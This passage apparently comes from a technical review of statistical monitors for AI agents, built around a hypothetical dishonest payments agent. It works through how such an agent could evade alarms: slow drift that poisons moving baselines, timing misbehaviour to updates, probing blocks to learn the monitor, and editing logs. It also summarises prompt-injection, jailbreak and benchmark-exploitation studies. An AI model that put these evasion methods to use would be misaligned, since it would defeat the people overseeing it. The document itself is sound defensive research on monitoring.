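These findings partly conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score missed many more failures. The two teams used different scores, which may explain the conflict. If a monitor rereads the whole run at every step, its latest score already reflects most of the accumulated evidence, so an e-process can add little. In the delay comparison, Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the runs that each alarm caught, so an alarm that catches additional difficult cases late will look slower.

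The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. At a limit of 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from above 90% to about 50% when the researchers replaced the maths checker's score with the model's own confidence in its words.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested the alarms on conversations in which people had tried over several turns to make a chatbot produce harmful content. All the alarms stayed within their false-alarm limits, but each caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks. On a second dataset of harmful requests, a monitor trained for that dataset caught nearly all of them. The attackers in these conversations were trying to get past the chatbot, not the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the weaknesses that an alarm inherits from its score.

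### CUSUMs on learned scores

Dubey's monitor, which feeds prediction errors to a CUSUM, keeps separate totals for what the agent writes, what actions it takes, and how uncertain the model is about its words. The alarm uses the largest total. If the monitor averaged them, a change that affected only the model's uncertainty would be diluted by dozens of other measurements. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest total in each healthy run, so it accounts for the correlation between steps and for the three chances of a false alarm.

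The study covers 2,823 runs, both healthy and failed. The failures were accidental, and most came from faults that Dubey injected, such as corrupted tool results and endless loops. The monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the dataset. It missed slow drifts away from the assigned goal, the failures that most resemble the work of a patient attacker. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and couldn't distinguish failures from successes when Dubey moved it to a different model without recalibrating it.

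In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. A plain program that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged no healthy runs. Such a check needs no benign baseline, but it works only where someone can specify the right answer.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to detect jailbreaks in which a user leads a chatbot step by step towards content it should refuse to produce. A small network reads the chatbot's internal state at each turn and estimates the risk r that the chatbot is about to comply. The CUSUM adds log(r/(1 − r)) − κ to a running total, where κ is the average of that logarithm in harmless conversations. If the total is high but below the alarm threshold, the system simulates eight attacking and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. It raises the alarm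 early if the simulated attacks increase the total much more than the harmless continuations do.

On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. The best competing method, which retrains the chatbot, averaged 0.31 to 0.55 turns of warning, with false alarms in 4.2% to 5.9%. Since SafeDream had more false alarms on every benchmark, part of its advantage may come from a more sensitive setting. An average warning of one turn can also include alarms that came too late.

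Yan and colleagues cite the CUSUM's optimality, but the proof doesn't cover their score. The network's input at each turn reflects the whole conversation so far, so a suspicious first message can count again in every later score. They also set the allowance, κ, exactly at the average harmless score, which breaks Murguia and Ruths' rule that the allowance must exceed the average when there is no attack. This hardly matters in a conversation of eight or nine turns, but if the payments company set its allowance this way, with a threshold ten times the typical size of one step's fluctuation, an honest agent would set off the alarm about every hundred actions.

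### What one evaluation of an alarm can support

Gao examines monitors that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers usually judge such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC doesn't show that an alarm will work. Suppose 8% of honest runs score higher than every dishonest run, and the other 92% score lower than every dishonest run. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of honest runs catches no dishonest runs. Gao found a similar real case. The first two rows below are for monitors that combine activations with the visible text, and the last two are for monitors that use activations alone.

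| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Bad cases caught with a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an input concerns a high-stakes situation | 0.957 | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted by an attacker | 0.922 | 0 of 38 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold possible |

In the third row, the only one with an adversary, an agent read a tool result that contained a planted instruction, and Gao ran each case ten times. Gao had set the thresholds on 100 separate honest cases to allow 10% false alarms, but the three main monitors produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. In the last row, Gao had only 23 honest cases for calibration, and a 5% limit needs 59,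 so the alarm stayed off. Gao declined to report the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

Gao uses these cases to separate three claims an evaluation might support. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the outcome. A stronger claim is that they predict the outcome better than a good monitor given only the same text. The strongest is that an alarm with a fixed threshold stays within its false-alarm limit and catches enough bad cases. None of the four evaluations supported the strongest claim. Two supported the middle claim, and the other two, including the one with planted instructions, supported only the weakest. Gao's thresholds also limit the average false-alarm rate, not the rate for each type of work. In the planted-instruction test, a monitor that used only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

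### Learned rules that place bets

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines an e-process with human-readable rules. Its system, LeBet, starts with yes-or-no facts about a run, such as whether a tool has just failed or the agent has repeated an action. It searches for combinations of these facts that are usually true in failing runs and less often in successful ones. At each step, the evidence goes up if the resulting rule set fires and down if it doesn't.

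Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on a coding agent that attempted 300 software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The search used 180 runs and chose seven rules from 5,356 candidate facts. At the reported settings, the evidence is multiplied by about 1.07 on each step where a rule fires and by about 0.77 on each step where none does, so one step without a rule firing cancels roughly four steps with one. Rules would have to fire on 73 steps in a row for the evidence to reach the threshold of 100.

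On the other 120 runs, LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and it saved 34% of the tokens. The false-positive rate was 13.64%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The threshold of 100 corresponds to a 1% limit on errors from the betting alone. Chen and colleagues also allowed for the rules firing unusually often in 10% of successful runs, and their full bound adds an allowance for learning the rules from limited data.

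These failures were also accidental. LeBet suits an agent that wastes money by repeating itself for hundreds of steps without making progress, but the payments agent could copy the customer table long before step 73.

### Why a false-alarm guarantee does not promise detection

Ville's inequality and the calibrated thresholds limit how often an alarm interrupts honest runs, but they don't guarantee detection, since an alarm that never fires would meet both limits. Any theorem about detection needs an assumption about how bad runs behave, and an adversary can choose to violate it.

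The e-process shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose the agent's scores follow a distribution q that matches neither the honest runs nor the bad runs used for training. If the scores are independent, the average growth of log M per step is

KL(q‖p_good) − KL(q‖p_bad)

The evidence grows only if q is closer to the bad behaviour in the training data than to honest behaviour. If an agent misbehaves more mildly than those examples, the evidence can shrink, making the alarm less likely to fire the longer the agent continues.

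For the payments agent, M is calculated for a dishonest agent that changes permissions in 1 of every 20 actions. If the agent changes them in 1 of 100 instead, twice the honest rate, log M falls by an average of 0.023 per action. At 1 in 50, four times the honest rate, log M rises by an average of only 0.0007 per action, and M would take about 6,600 actions, or 13 working days, to reach an alarm threshold of 100. An e-process designed for the 1 in 50 rate would need about 350 actions, but the company would have to know the rate in advance.

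Some of these methods offer guarantees about missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the roles of good and bad runs to limit the miss rate instead, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on missed failures. Both results require future bad runs to resemble past ones statistically. This assumption is reasonable for a coding agent that keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. It fails for an agent that changes its behaviour to lower its score, which the agent can do without raising the false-alarm rate. The payments company would still need a red team to learn how many thefts its alarm would catch.

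## Setting alarms when honest behaviour keeps changing

An alarm threshold calibrated on past runs keeps false alarms within its set limit only while new honest runs resemble the old ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that a deployed language-model system can see changes in its users, their requests, retrieved documents, tools, feedback and the model itself. The monitor's own model or prompt can change too. Any of these changes can shift the benign baseline without any misbehaviour.

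Xie doesn't measure these shifts, but others have measured some. Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after a change of model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured changes in a judge, a language model that scores the quality of other models' answers from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average score for the same chatbot answers by −0.01 to +0.07, depending on the criterion. Giving the original judge a stricter prompt moved the average by −0.15 to +0.03 for chatbot answers and by −0.23 to −0.10 for summaries.

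*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a change in an agent's environment. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents must rewrite code that the designers removed from a software project, but the project's version history still contained the original. After the maintainers deleted that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. A baseline fitted before the fix would have counted copying the original code as normal work, and would have been wrong afterwards.

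### What a shift does to a CUSUM

Suppose the payments company subtracts the honest average from every suspicion score, so that honest scores average zero, and suppose their standard deviation is 1. The company sets the allowance k at 0.5 and the threshold h at 5. If the scores are independent and Gaussian, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 actions.

The company then starts moving its systems to a new cloud provider. The agent's honest work involves more odd-looking commands, which raises its average score by 0.7. This is realistic, since the largest shift from Li's change of model would be about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The CUSUM total G now rises by an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per action. At a steady rate it would reach 5 after 25 actions, but random variation shortens the average to about 19.

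Raising k to 1.2 stops these alarms, because honest scores again average 0.5 below the allowance. But when the move is finished and the honest average returns to zero, misbehaviour can add 0.7 to every score and still average 0.5 below the allowance.

| Honest average | Added by misbehaviour | Actions to an alarm, k = 0.5 | Actions to an alarm, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 930 | About 900,000 |
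| 0.7 | 0 | 19 | 930 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 19 | 930 |

The last two rows are the same because the CUSUM receives only the total score. With k at 0.5, it constantly interrupts honest work, and with k at 1.2, it takes about two working days to detect the dishonest agent.

A downward shift is easier to overlook because it causes no alarms. If a new version of the monitor scores everything 0.7 lower, an allowance of 0.5 has the same effect that an allowance of 1.2 had before.

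### Baselines that move with the agent

The company could recalculate the baseline continuously from recent scores. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on five simulated agents, each a language model with a memory, that answered one another's questions. The answers to ten of the 50 questions kept changing, so honest agents had to keep learning. The monitor summarised the group's behaviour as one number per step and raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its baseline.

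Honest learning caused repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, but the monitored number mostly stayed within its limits when the baseline came from the latest 200 steps.

The moving baseline also hid a slow attack. From step 400, one agent began answering some questions with a planted phrase instead of the information in its memory. When the probability of this rose to 75% within 10 steps, the alarm fired. When the same rise took 800 steps, the baseline rose too, and the number mostly stayed within its limits. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

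Helm and colleagues prove that for any adaptive scheme of this kind, some undetected attack can shift the group by any amount below a ceiling that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same choice between flagging honest learning and missing slow attackers. Their experiment is somewhat artificial because the method calculated each step's number using data from later steps, which a live monitor would not have.

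An attacker can poison a moving baseline by raising its scores slowly. Suppose the payments company's CUSUM compares each score with the average of the previous 200. An agent that raises its average score by 0.0005 per action stays 0.05 above this baseline, far below the allowance of 0.5. After 10,000 actions, or four working weeks, its average score has risen by 5 points. The alarm would fire about 16 times in those weeks, compared with 11 for an honest agent, and the extra alarms could easily pass for bad luck. With a fixed baseline, the agent's average score would exceed the allowance after 1,000 actions, and alarms would soon become frequent.

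The company can limit this by also comparing the moving baseline with the original one. If an engineer has to review the agent's work whenever the two differ by more than one point, a slow attacker can gain only one point between reviews.

### Finding out whether the monitor has changed

When scores shift, the company needs to know whether the agent or the monitor changed. To find out, Li uses anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

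Li tracks the gap with an e-process. Let q be the average gap at the start and g the gap on the latest anchor, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each anchor multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is a stake chosen from earlier gaps only. While the judge is unchanged, g averages q and the multiplier averages 1, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms. A second e-process bets the other way, because a judge can become either stricter or more lenient. With five quality criteria there are ten e-processes, and a 10% limit on false alarms puts the threshold for each at 10/0.1 = 100.

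The tests used human-rated chatbot answers and summaries. Each stream contained 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. Li had 200 anchors and scored one after every five items. The table gives the results for 60 streams per condition, with chatbot answers first and summaries second.

| Alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected new model | Detected stricter prompt | Detected artificial shift of −0.25 |
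|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares the recent average gap with the baseline after every new observation. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies to each comparison, not to the whole stream. In 16 of the 60 chatbot streams and 10 of the 60 summary streams, the test raised an alarm before the judge had changed, and these early alarms account for all the detections it missed.

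The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms low but often missed the change of model. It also needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold, while the e-process needed none. But the e-process was slow to detect subtle changes. On chatbot answers, its median delay was 120 items for the artificial shift and 498 for the new model.

This delay matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the main alarm may fire first and the change may be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of items after the main alarm, and attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm fires in that time. With a wait of 50 items, the stricter prompt led to the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 chatbot streams. A wait of 300 items cut this to 10. The number of anchors also matters. For the artificial shift, when 50 anchors were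 used and one was scored every 20 items, the change was attributed to the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams, compared with none for the larger set.

The payments company could use a few hundred recorded runs, labelled by its engineers, as anchors, but these runs would reveal only changes in the monitor. If scores on the recorded runs stay the same while the agent's scores rise, either the agent's work has changed or it is misbehaving. Li's rule also attributes the alarms to the judge when both fire close together, even if the chatbot changed too. If the agent began misbehaving just after a monitor update, the company could therefore dismiss its alarm as a monitor problem. The company should pause the agent while it investigates.

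### Allowing a range of honest behaviour

Another approach is to specify in advance how much honest behaviour may vary. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) build monitors that limit false alarms for a whole set of allowed models. The monitor bets at each step on what will happen next, as in an ordinary e-process, but a bet is fair only if its average payoff is at most 1 under every model in the set.

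In one example, an agent tries to move right along a line, and the allowed models give each attempt a 65% to 85% chance of success. Wind raises the true chance to 95%. A bet against the allowed models multiplies the evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. The bet is fair because even at 85%, the highest allowed success rate, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, just below 1. At 95%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.045 per step on average, so the evidence reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, after about 67 steps.

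The fastest possible growth is the KL divergence from the true process to the nearest allowed model. Enlarging the set of allowed models brings the nearest one closer and slows detection. The next table applies this to the payments agent, with a false-alarm limit of 1% over the whole run. It assumes that the agent misbehaves from its first action and that the monitor's bets are tuned to the agent's exact rate of permission changes.

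| Highest honest rate allowed | Actions to detect a rate of 1 in 20 | Actions to detect a rate of 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 65 | 360 |
| 1 in 100 | 112 | 1,180 |
| 1 in 50 | 283 | No reliable detection |
| 1 in 20 | No reliable detection | No reliable detection |

If the misbehaviour lies within the allowed set, the false-alarm limit applies to it too, so the alarm has at most a 1% chance of ever firing, however the bets are chosen. The set also allows the true model to change at every step, so an attacker can stay at the set's most favourable edge for the whole run.

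Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems. In all 148 cases where the allowed set contained the true process, false alarms stayed below the 5% limit. Their general-purpose monitor missed the mismatch in 5.0% of the runs where a monitor that knew the true process detected one. Two earlier designs, adapted to work with allowed sets, missed it in 15.8% and 21.5% of those runs. The simulated systems had a known list of possible next states and a range for each probability. The payments company would have to estimate such ranges itself, and making them wide enough to avoid false alarms would let an attacker change the agent's behaviour more without being detected.

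### Conformal and nonparametric alarms

Conformal test martingales compare each new case with earlier ones (Prinster, Han and colleagues, *WATCH*, 2025), so they don't need a model of honest behaviour. Suppose four of the payments agent's 99 earlier runs scored higher than its latest run, and none tied with it. The latest run's conformal p-value is then a random number between 0.04 and 0.05. If all the runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the runs' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

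The monitor bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the evidence by 1.5 − p, or about 1.45 for this run. The average multiplier is 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. Even with p-values this small, the evidence would need 13 runs in a row to reach a threshold of 100.

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any change in the data, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the hospital starts treating more young adults, the monitor gives more weight to young adults in the old data and does not raise an alarm. It should raise one if a new microbe makes children unusually ill, because the same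 kind of patient now has a different outcome. A second martingale, which uses only patient characteristics, helps distinguish the two cases.

For the payments company, the assignment corresponds to the patient and the suspicion score to the outcome. If the agent gets more database work than before, the monitor can give earlier database jobs more weight. If the type of job is entirely new, there are no earlier jobs to weight. An agent that has always misbehaved in the same way would also look normal compared with its own past. Kurečka and colleagues add that exchangeability is usually a poor assumption for sequences in which each step depends on earlier ones. Comparing whole runs is therefore safer than comparing individual actions, though runs can also affect one another.

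E-detectors address a different weakness, the slowness of a single e-process when an agent starts out honest. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives each possible starting time its own e-process. One version of the e-detector adds these e-processes and raises an alarm when the total reaches γ. Each e-process averages at most 1 during honest work, so the total at the time of a false alarm averages no more than the average number of steps taken. Because that total is at least γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps.

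This argument works for a whole family of honest distributions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) also prove explicit upper limits on the worst average delay for some versions of the method in *E-detectors*. But those limits depend on how the data change, and an e-detector that allows a wider family of honest behaviour detects changes more slowly, for the same reason as the monitors above.

### Separate baselines, anchor tasks and resets

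Separate baselines for each type of task can reveal changes that an overall average hides. In one of Li's tests, chatbot answers got worse on one criterion in one topic. An alarm that pooled all topics never detected the change, while one that tested each topic separately did, using the same number of scores from the expensive judge. In a similar case from Kurečka and colleagues, wind made moves to the right succeed more often and moves to the left less often. One of the earlier monitor designs missed the change because the two effects cancelled out.

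Setting a separate threshold for each type of task requires more calibration. If each type needs 59 honest runs, ten types need 590. The task type should come from the engineer's assignment, because an agent that could choose its own type might pick the one with the most lenient baseline.

Anchor tasks could test the agent as well as the monitor. Before releasing each new version of the agent, the company could give it the same 200 jobs on a copy of the company's systems and measure how far the average score moves. This would show how an honest update changes the score on those jobs, but it would miss an agent that behaves well on familiar tests and misbehaves elsewhere.

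Xie suggests that when a known update changes the baseline, old calibration guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. But resetting the CUSUM discards evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose the payments company updates the agent every week and sets G to zero each time. An agent that doubles its rate of permission changes from 1 in 200 actions to 1 in 100 adds about 4.9 to the evidence in a week on average. The alarm triggers at 7.8, so the agent would often reach the next reset without setting it off. The company should keep the old total and run the old and new monitors side by side until the new one has enough data.

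Anyone setting a new baseline also has to check that the runs used for it are honest. Zhong and colleagues offer a tool for this that groups similar actions and highlights those that one model takes more often than others. On the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the model iQuest had searched the version history for solutions. These searches made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions but formed a visible cluster. A person still has to judge each cluster, because many differences between models are legitimate. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's searches, it classified the search as routine until they gave it a report of the problem.

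### When scores cannot settle the question

Suppose the payments company reorganises its accounts one week, and the agent's honest permission changes rise from 1 in 200 actions to 1 in 50. In another week, a dishonest agent makes the same number of permission changes to prepare a theft. If the monitor's scores have the same distribution in both weeks, adaptive baselines and larger calibration sets don't help tell the weeks apart.

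The company would have to check whether an engineer requested the reorganisation, which accounts gained access and whether the task required that access. An honest shift caused by a software update should begin when the update is installed and appear in other agents that received it. The timing is weaker evidence, though, because a dishonest agent could wait for the update before it starts misbehaving.

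## How much an attacker must know about the detector

A dishonest agent that waits for a software update before misbehaving is exploiting what it knows about its monitor. Control theorists usually assume the attacker knows far more. In most of the results above, the attacker knows the plant's equations, the noise statistics and the detector's design, and in some it also knows the false-alarm interval γ. Few real attackers know this much, so the assumption can seem needlessly pessimistic.

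The result assumes a fully informed attacker so that it doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so extra knowledge never reduces the most damage it can do without triggering the alarm. A limit on damage that holds for a fully informed attacker therefore holds for every less informed one, and the operator doesn't have to guess how much an attacker knows.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) adds the practical reason that an attacker with enough time may be able to work out the plant and its controller from recorded sensor data and get the detector's design from leaked documents.

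### What different attacks require

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe an attacker by three resources: its knowledge of the plant, controller and detector; the data it can read; and the signals or equipment it can alter. They tested four attacks on four connected water tanks that a remote computer controlled over a wireless network.

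| Attack | Knowledge it needs | Data it reads | What it alters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks sensor readings | No alarm, and little change in the water levels |
| Replay | None to fake the readings | The readings it will play back | Sensor readings, plus a physical theft of water | Emptied a tank with no alarm |
| Bias injection | How the controlled plant and the detector respond to a constant error | None | Some sensor readings and control signals | Overflowed a tank with no alarm |
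| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the plant, but nothing about the controller or detector | None | All control signals | Emptied a tank before the alarm |

A fifth type, the covert attack, needs complete knowledge of all three components. Teixeira and colleagues did not test it on the tanks.

In the replay test, the attacker replayed old readings from one sensor while draining a tank for 80 seconds, and continued until the water levels had recovered. Because the attacker falsified only one of the two sensors, it had to know enough about the pipes to choose a tank whose draining would not show up on the other sensor. The zero-dynamics attack emptied its tank in 25 seconds. The alarm fired shortly afterwards, when the attacker's model no longer described the plant.

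Both attacks caused damage without any knowledge of the detector, so keeping its threshold secret would not have prevented them. An AI agent may not need to know how its monitor scores behavior either. If the payments agent can edit the log its monitor reads, it can fill the log with records of honest work without knowing how they are scored. If it can reach the customer table through a system that keeps no log, it needs to know only what the monitor records. To keep a visible theft just below the threshold, however, the agent would have to estimate its own scores.

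### Randomising the threshold

Even if an attacker learns the detector's whole design, the defender can keep the current threshold secret by choosing it at random. Umsonst and colleagues study an operator who draws a threshold from a short list at the start of each period. The attacker knows the list and the odds but not the latest draw. Changing the alarm threshold does not affect the controller, whereas other random defences switch sensors or add noise to the control signals, which can make the plant run worse.

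In the resulting game, a larger attack does more damage but exceeds more of the thresholds, and the attacker gains nothing if the alarm fires. Both the damage and the false alarms count as losses for the defender.

Suppose the payments company's monitor checks data transfers before they run, and each false alarm costs $2,000. A strict threshold causes five false alarms a week and a lenient one causes one. A dishonest agent can attempt a small theft worth $6,000, which passes both thresholds, or a large theft worth $20,000, which passes only the lenient one. The company's weekly costs are:

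| | Small theft | Large theft |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | $10,000 + $6,000 = $16,000 | $10,000 (theft blocked) |
| Lenient threshold | $2,000 + $6,000 = $8,000 | $2,000 + $20,000 = $22,000 |

If the agent knows the threshold, the company's best choice is to be strict every week, at a cost of $16,000.

Now suppose the company draws the strict threshold with probability 70%. A large theft then succeeds 30% of the time and earns the agent an average of 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, the same as a small theft. If the agent attempts the large theft 40% of the time, the lenient threshold costs the company an extra 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 in thefts and saves it $8,000 in false alarms. Neither side can do better by changing its odds, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The company pays an average of $7,600 for false alarms and $6,000 for thefts, or $13,600 in total.

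The saving of $2,400 a week comes entirely from fewer false alarms. The average theft is still $6,000, but the company now loses $20,000 in 12% of weeks, which never happens under a permanently strict threshold. A company that could not survive a large theft would be better off with the strict threshold, despite its higher average cost.

The saving also depends on keeping each week's threshold secret. An agent that learned it would take $6,000 in strict weeks and $20,000 in lenient ones. The company's average cost would rise to $17,800, more than if it had never randomised. The same thing happens if a blocked attempt has no consequences, because the agent can try the large theft first and fall back on the small one. The company therefore has to suspend the agent after a block, not just reject the transfer.

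Umsonst and colleagues assume that a detected attacker gets no payoff, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption that mostly helps the defender. The assumption is reasonable for a monitor that can hold a transfer, but not for one that only reads a log of completed actions.

Their game also allows for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants, or whether an attacker exists. In this example, the strict threshold costs $8,000 more in false alarms and can prevent a $20,000 loss, so the company should use it only if it thinks the agent is at least 40% likely to be dishonest. If the large theft would cost $5 million, that figure falls to 0.16%.

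### Experiments with attackers who know the defence

Two experiments from 2026 tested defences for AI agents against attackers who knew about those defences. The attackers were outsiders who planted instructions in material that an otherwise honest agent would read.

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) give the agent fake tools and credentials that legitimate tasks never require, along with a list of approved values for details such as payment recipients. An alarm fires if the agent uses one of the fakes or a value that isn't on the list. They wrote 48 attacks covering three levels of attacker knowledge: knowing only that some defence exists, knowing the names of the fake tools, and knowing everything about the detector. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on four models, for a total of 1,728 runs.

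| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 |

The first two models are commercial, and every successful attack on them raised an alarm. But there were only 43 such attacks, all against one model, so the true evasion rate could be as high as 7% even if the attacks were independent. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks raised no alarm. Rassul and Rashid attribute all seven to two gaps in the detector that they consider fixable. They report results by model, not by level of knowledge, so the figures don't show whether knowing more about the detector helped the attacker.

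The tailored attacks may also have been weaker than those a well-informed attacker could design. In the ordinary tests, 12 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed raised no alarm. Attacks designed to avoid detection should do at least as well, yet none of the 43 tailored attacks succeeded. The two tests may have counted success differently, though. Rassul and Rashid cite earlier work in which attackers who knew the defence got past all 12 systems tested, with a success rate above 90%.

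*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that blocks suspicious text before it reaches the agent and uses a language model to write new rules when an attack gets through. Four such rules cut the success rate of a set of new attacks on one agent from 77% to 38.5%. The researchers then let an attacker read those rules and rewrite each blocked attack up to five times, learning after each attempt only whether the defence had blocked it. Of 113 previously blocked attacks, 38 got through. Another 50 contained text that the attacker could not change without losing its target, so the attacker succeeded with 60% of the 63 attacks it could rewrite.

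Liang and colleagues updated the system once, using the 38 successful rewrites as examples, and it then blocked them all. The false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, which would mean 10 mistaken blocks a day instead of 2 if the payments company scanned 500 documents a day. Blocking these 38 rewrites doesn't show how the system would handle new ones, and Liang and colleagues describe no second round of attacks. In a separate test, rules written from observed attacks raised detection of unseen attacks only from 16% to 30%.

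A detector can also work without examples of attacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that models only safe data and flags inputs that produce unusual activity inside a language model. With false alarms on 5% of safe cases, one version caught 45% to 72% of unsafe cases on the five larger models in the study, while a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91% to 96%. The unsafe cases came from existing test collections, so these rates do not measure how well the detectors resist an attacker who adapts to them.

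An attacker needs to know what ordinary data look like to get past this kind of detector, but doesn't need to know which attacks the defender has seen before. An outsider might have to guess, but the payments agent does ordinary work every day. Even so, the agent might find making its internal activity look ordinary harder than issuing ordinary commands.

### How an agent could learn about its monitor

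An outsider's knowledge is useful only if the agent carries out the outsider's instructions correctly. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, some planted instructions warned the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but the agents still called the fake tools 87 times. A dishonest agent chooses its own actions, so it could avoid a tool it knew was a trap. Outsiders' low success rates are therefore not an upper limit on what a dishonest agent could do with the same knowledge. The agent may know less about the monitor at first, but it has several ways to learn more.

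Public documents are the easiest source of information about a detector. The code for all three of these detectors is online, where an agent with web access could read it, and a language model may have learned about a published monitor from its training text. The payments agent can also read configuration files, which might contain the monitor's prompt or threshold.

An agent could learn about its monitor through training, even without being given a description of it. If a developer penalises the agent whenever the monitor flags its behaviour, the agent might learn to work honestly, or to misbehave only in ways the monitor misses. Both would lower the monitor's suspicion scores, so the developer would need a second monitor, not used in training, to help tell which had happened.

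An agent can also learn from the actions its monitor blocks. Each attempt gives it a yes-or-no answer, and Liang and colleagues' attacker needed at most five answers for each successful rewrite, although it could also read the rules. The payments agent takes 500 actions a day, so it could collect far more answers. Anthropic's check for its coding agent, described earlier, has the agent try a different approach after a block. This lets an honest agent continue working, but it also gives a dishonest agent another attempt. A silent alarm would reveal less to the agent but would not stop an irreversible action. As a compromise, the company could let the agent continue after blocking a harmless command but suspend it after blocking a data transfer.

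### What uncertainty does to the guarantee

If an attacker knows less than a theorem assumes, the ceiling on undetected damage is still valid but may be much higher than the actual damage. For example, if the thermometer attacker doesn't know whether a budget of 0.01 per step is safe and limits itself to 0.0001, it raises the variance of the residual by 2% instead of 21%. The operator can't rely on this difference, because an attacker who learns more about the detector can use the full budget without setting off more alarms.

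A poorly informed attacker may also exceed the stealth budget by mistake, and the ceiling then no longer applies. If the payments agent doesn't know that a monitor reads its log, it might copy the whole customer table at once. An agent that knew might take only a few records to avoid setting off the alarm. Keeping the monitor secret would then help the company catch the agent, but only after the data had been copied.

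For a learned monitor, the company's only evidence is how often test attacks succeed, which depends on what the testers knew. A low success rate among testers who had never seen the monitor is weak evidence that an agent that has seen it would fail. The company should give its red team the monitor's prompt, scores and threshold, and use the results to decide what the agent may access. Keeping those details from the agent may still make an attack harder, but the company can't measure how much the agent already knows about the monitor.

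## Whether an agent can track its own accumulated suspicion

A red team that has the monitor's prompt, scores and threshold can plan an attack around them, but an agent with the same information would still have to apply it over hundreds or thousands of actions. An attacker who falsifies a plant's sensors can compute the exact CUSUM total G before sending each false reading, as in the surge attack on the chemical reactor.

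An AI agent has no such formula. To track its accumulated suspicion, it would need to predict the score each action will get, know the benign baseline, keep a tally over a long run, and take suspicious actions at the low rate it intends. None of the studies described below tests all four abilities together. Most test only one, for another purpose such as saving computing time.

### Predicting a score

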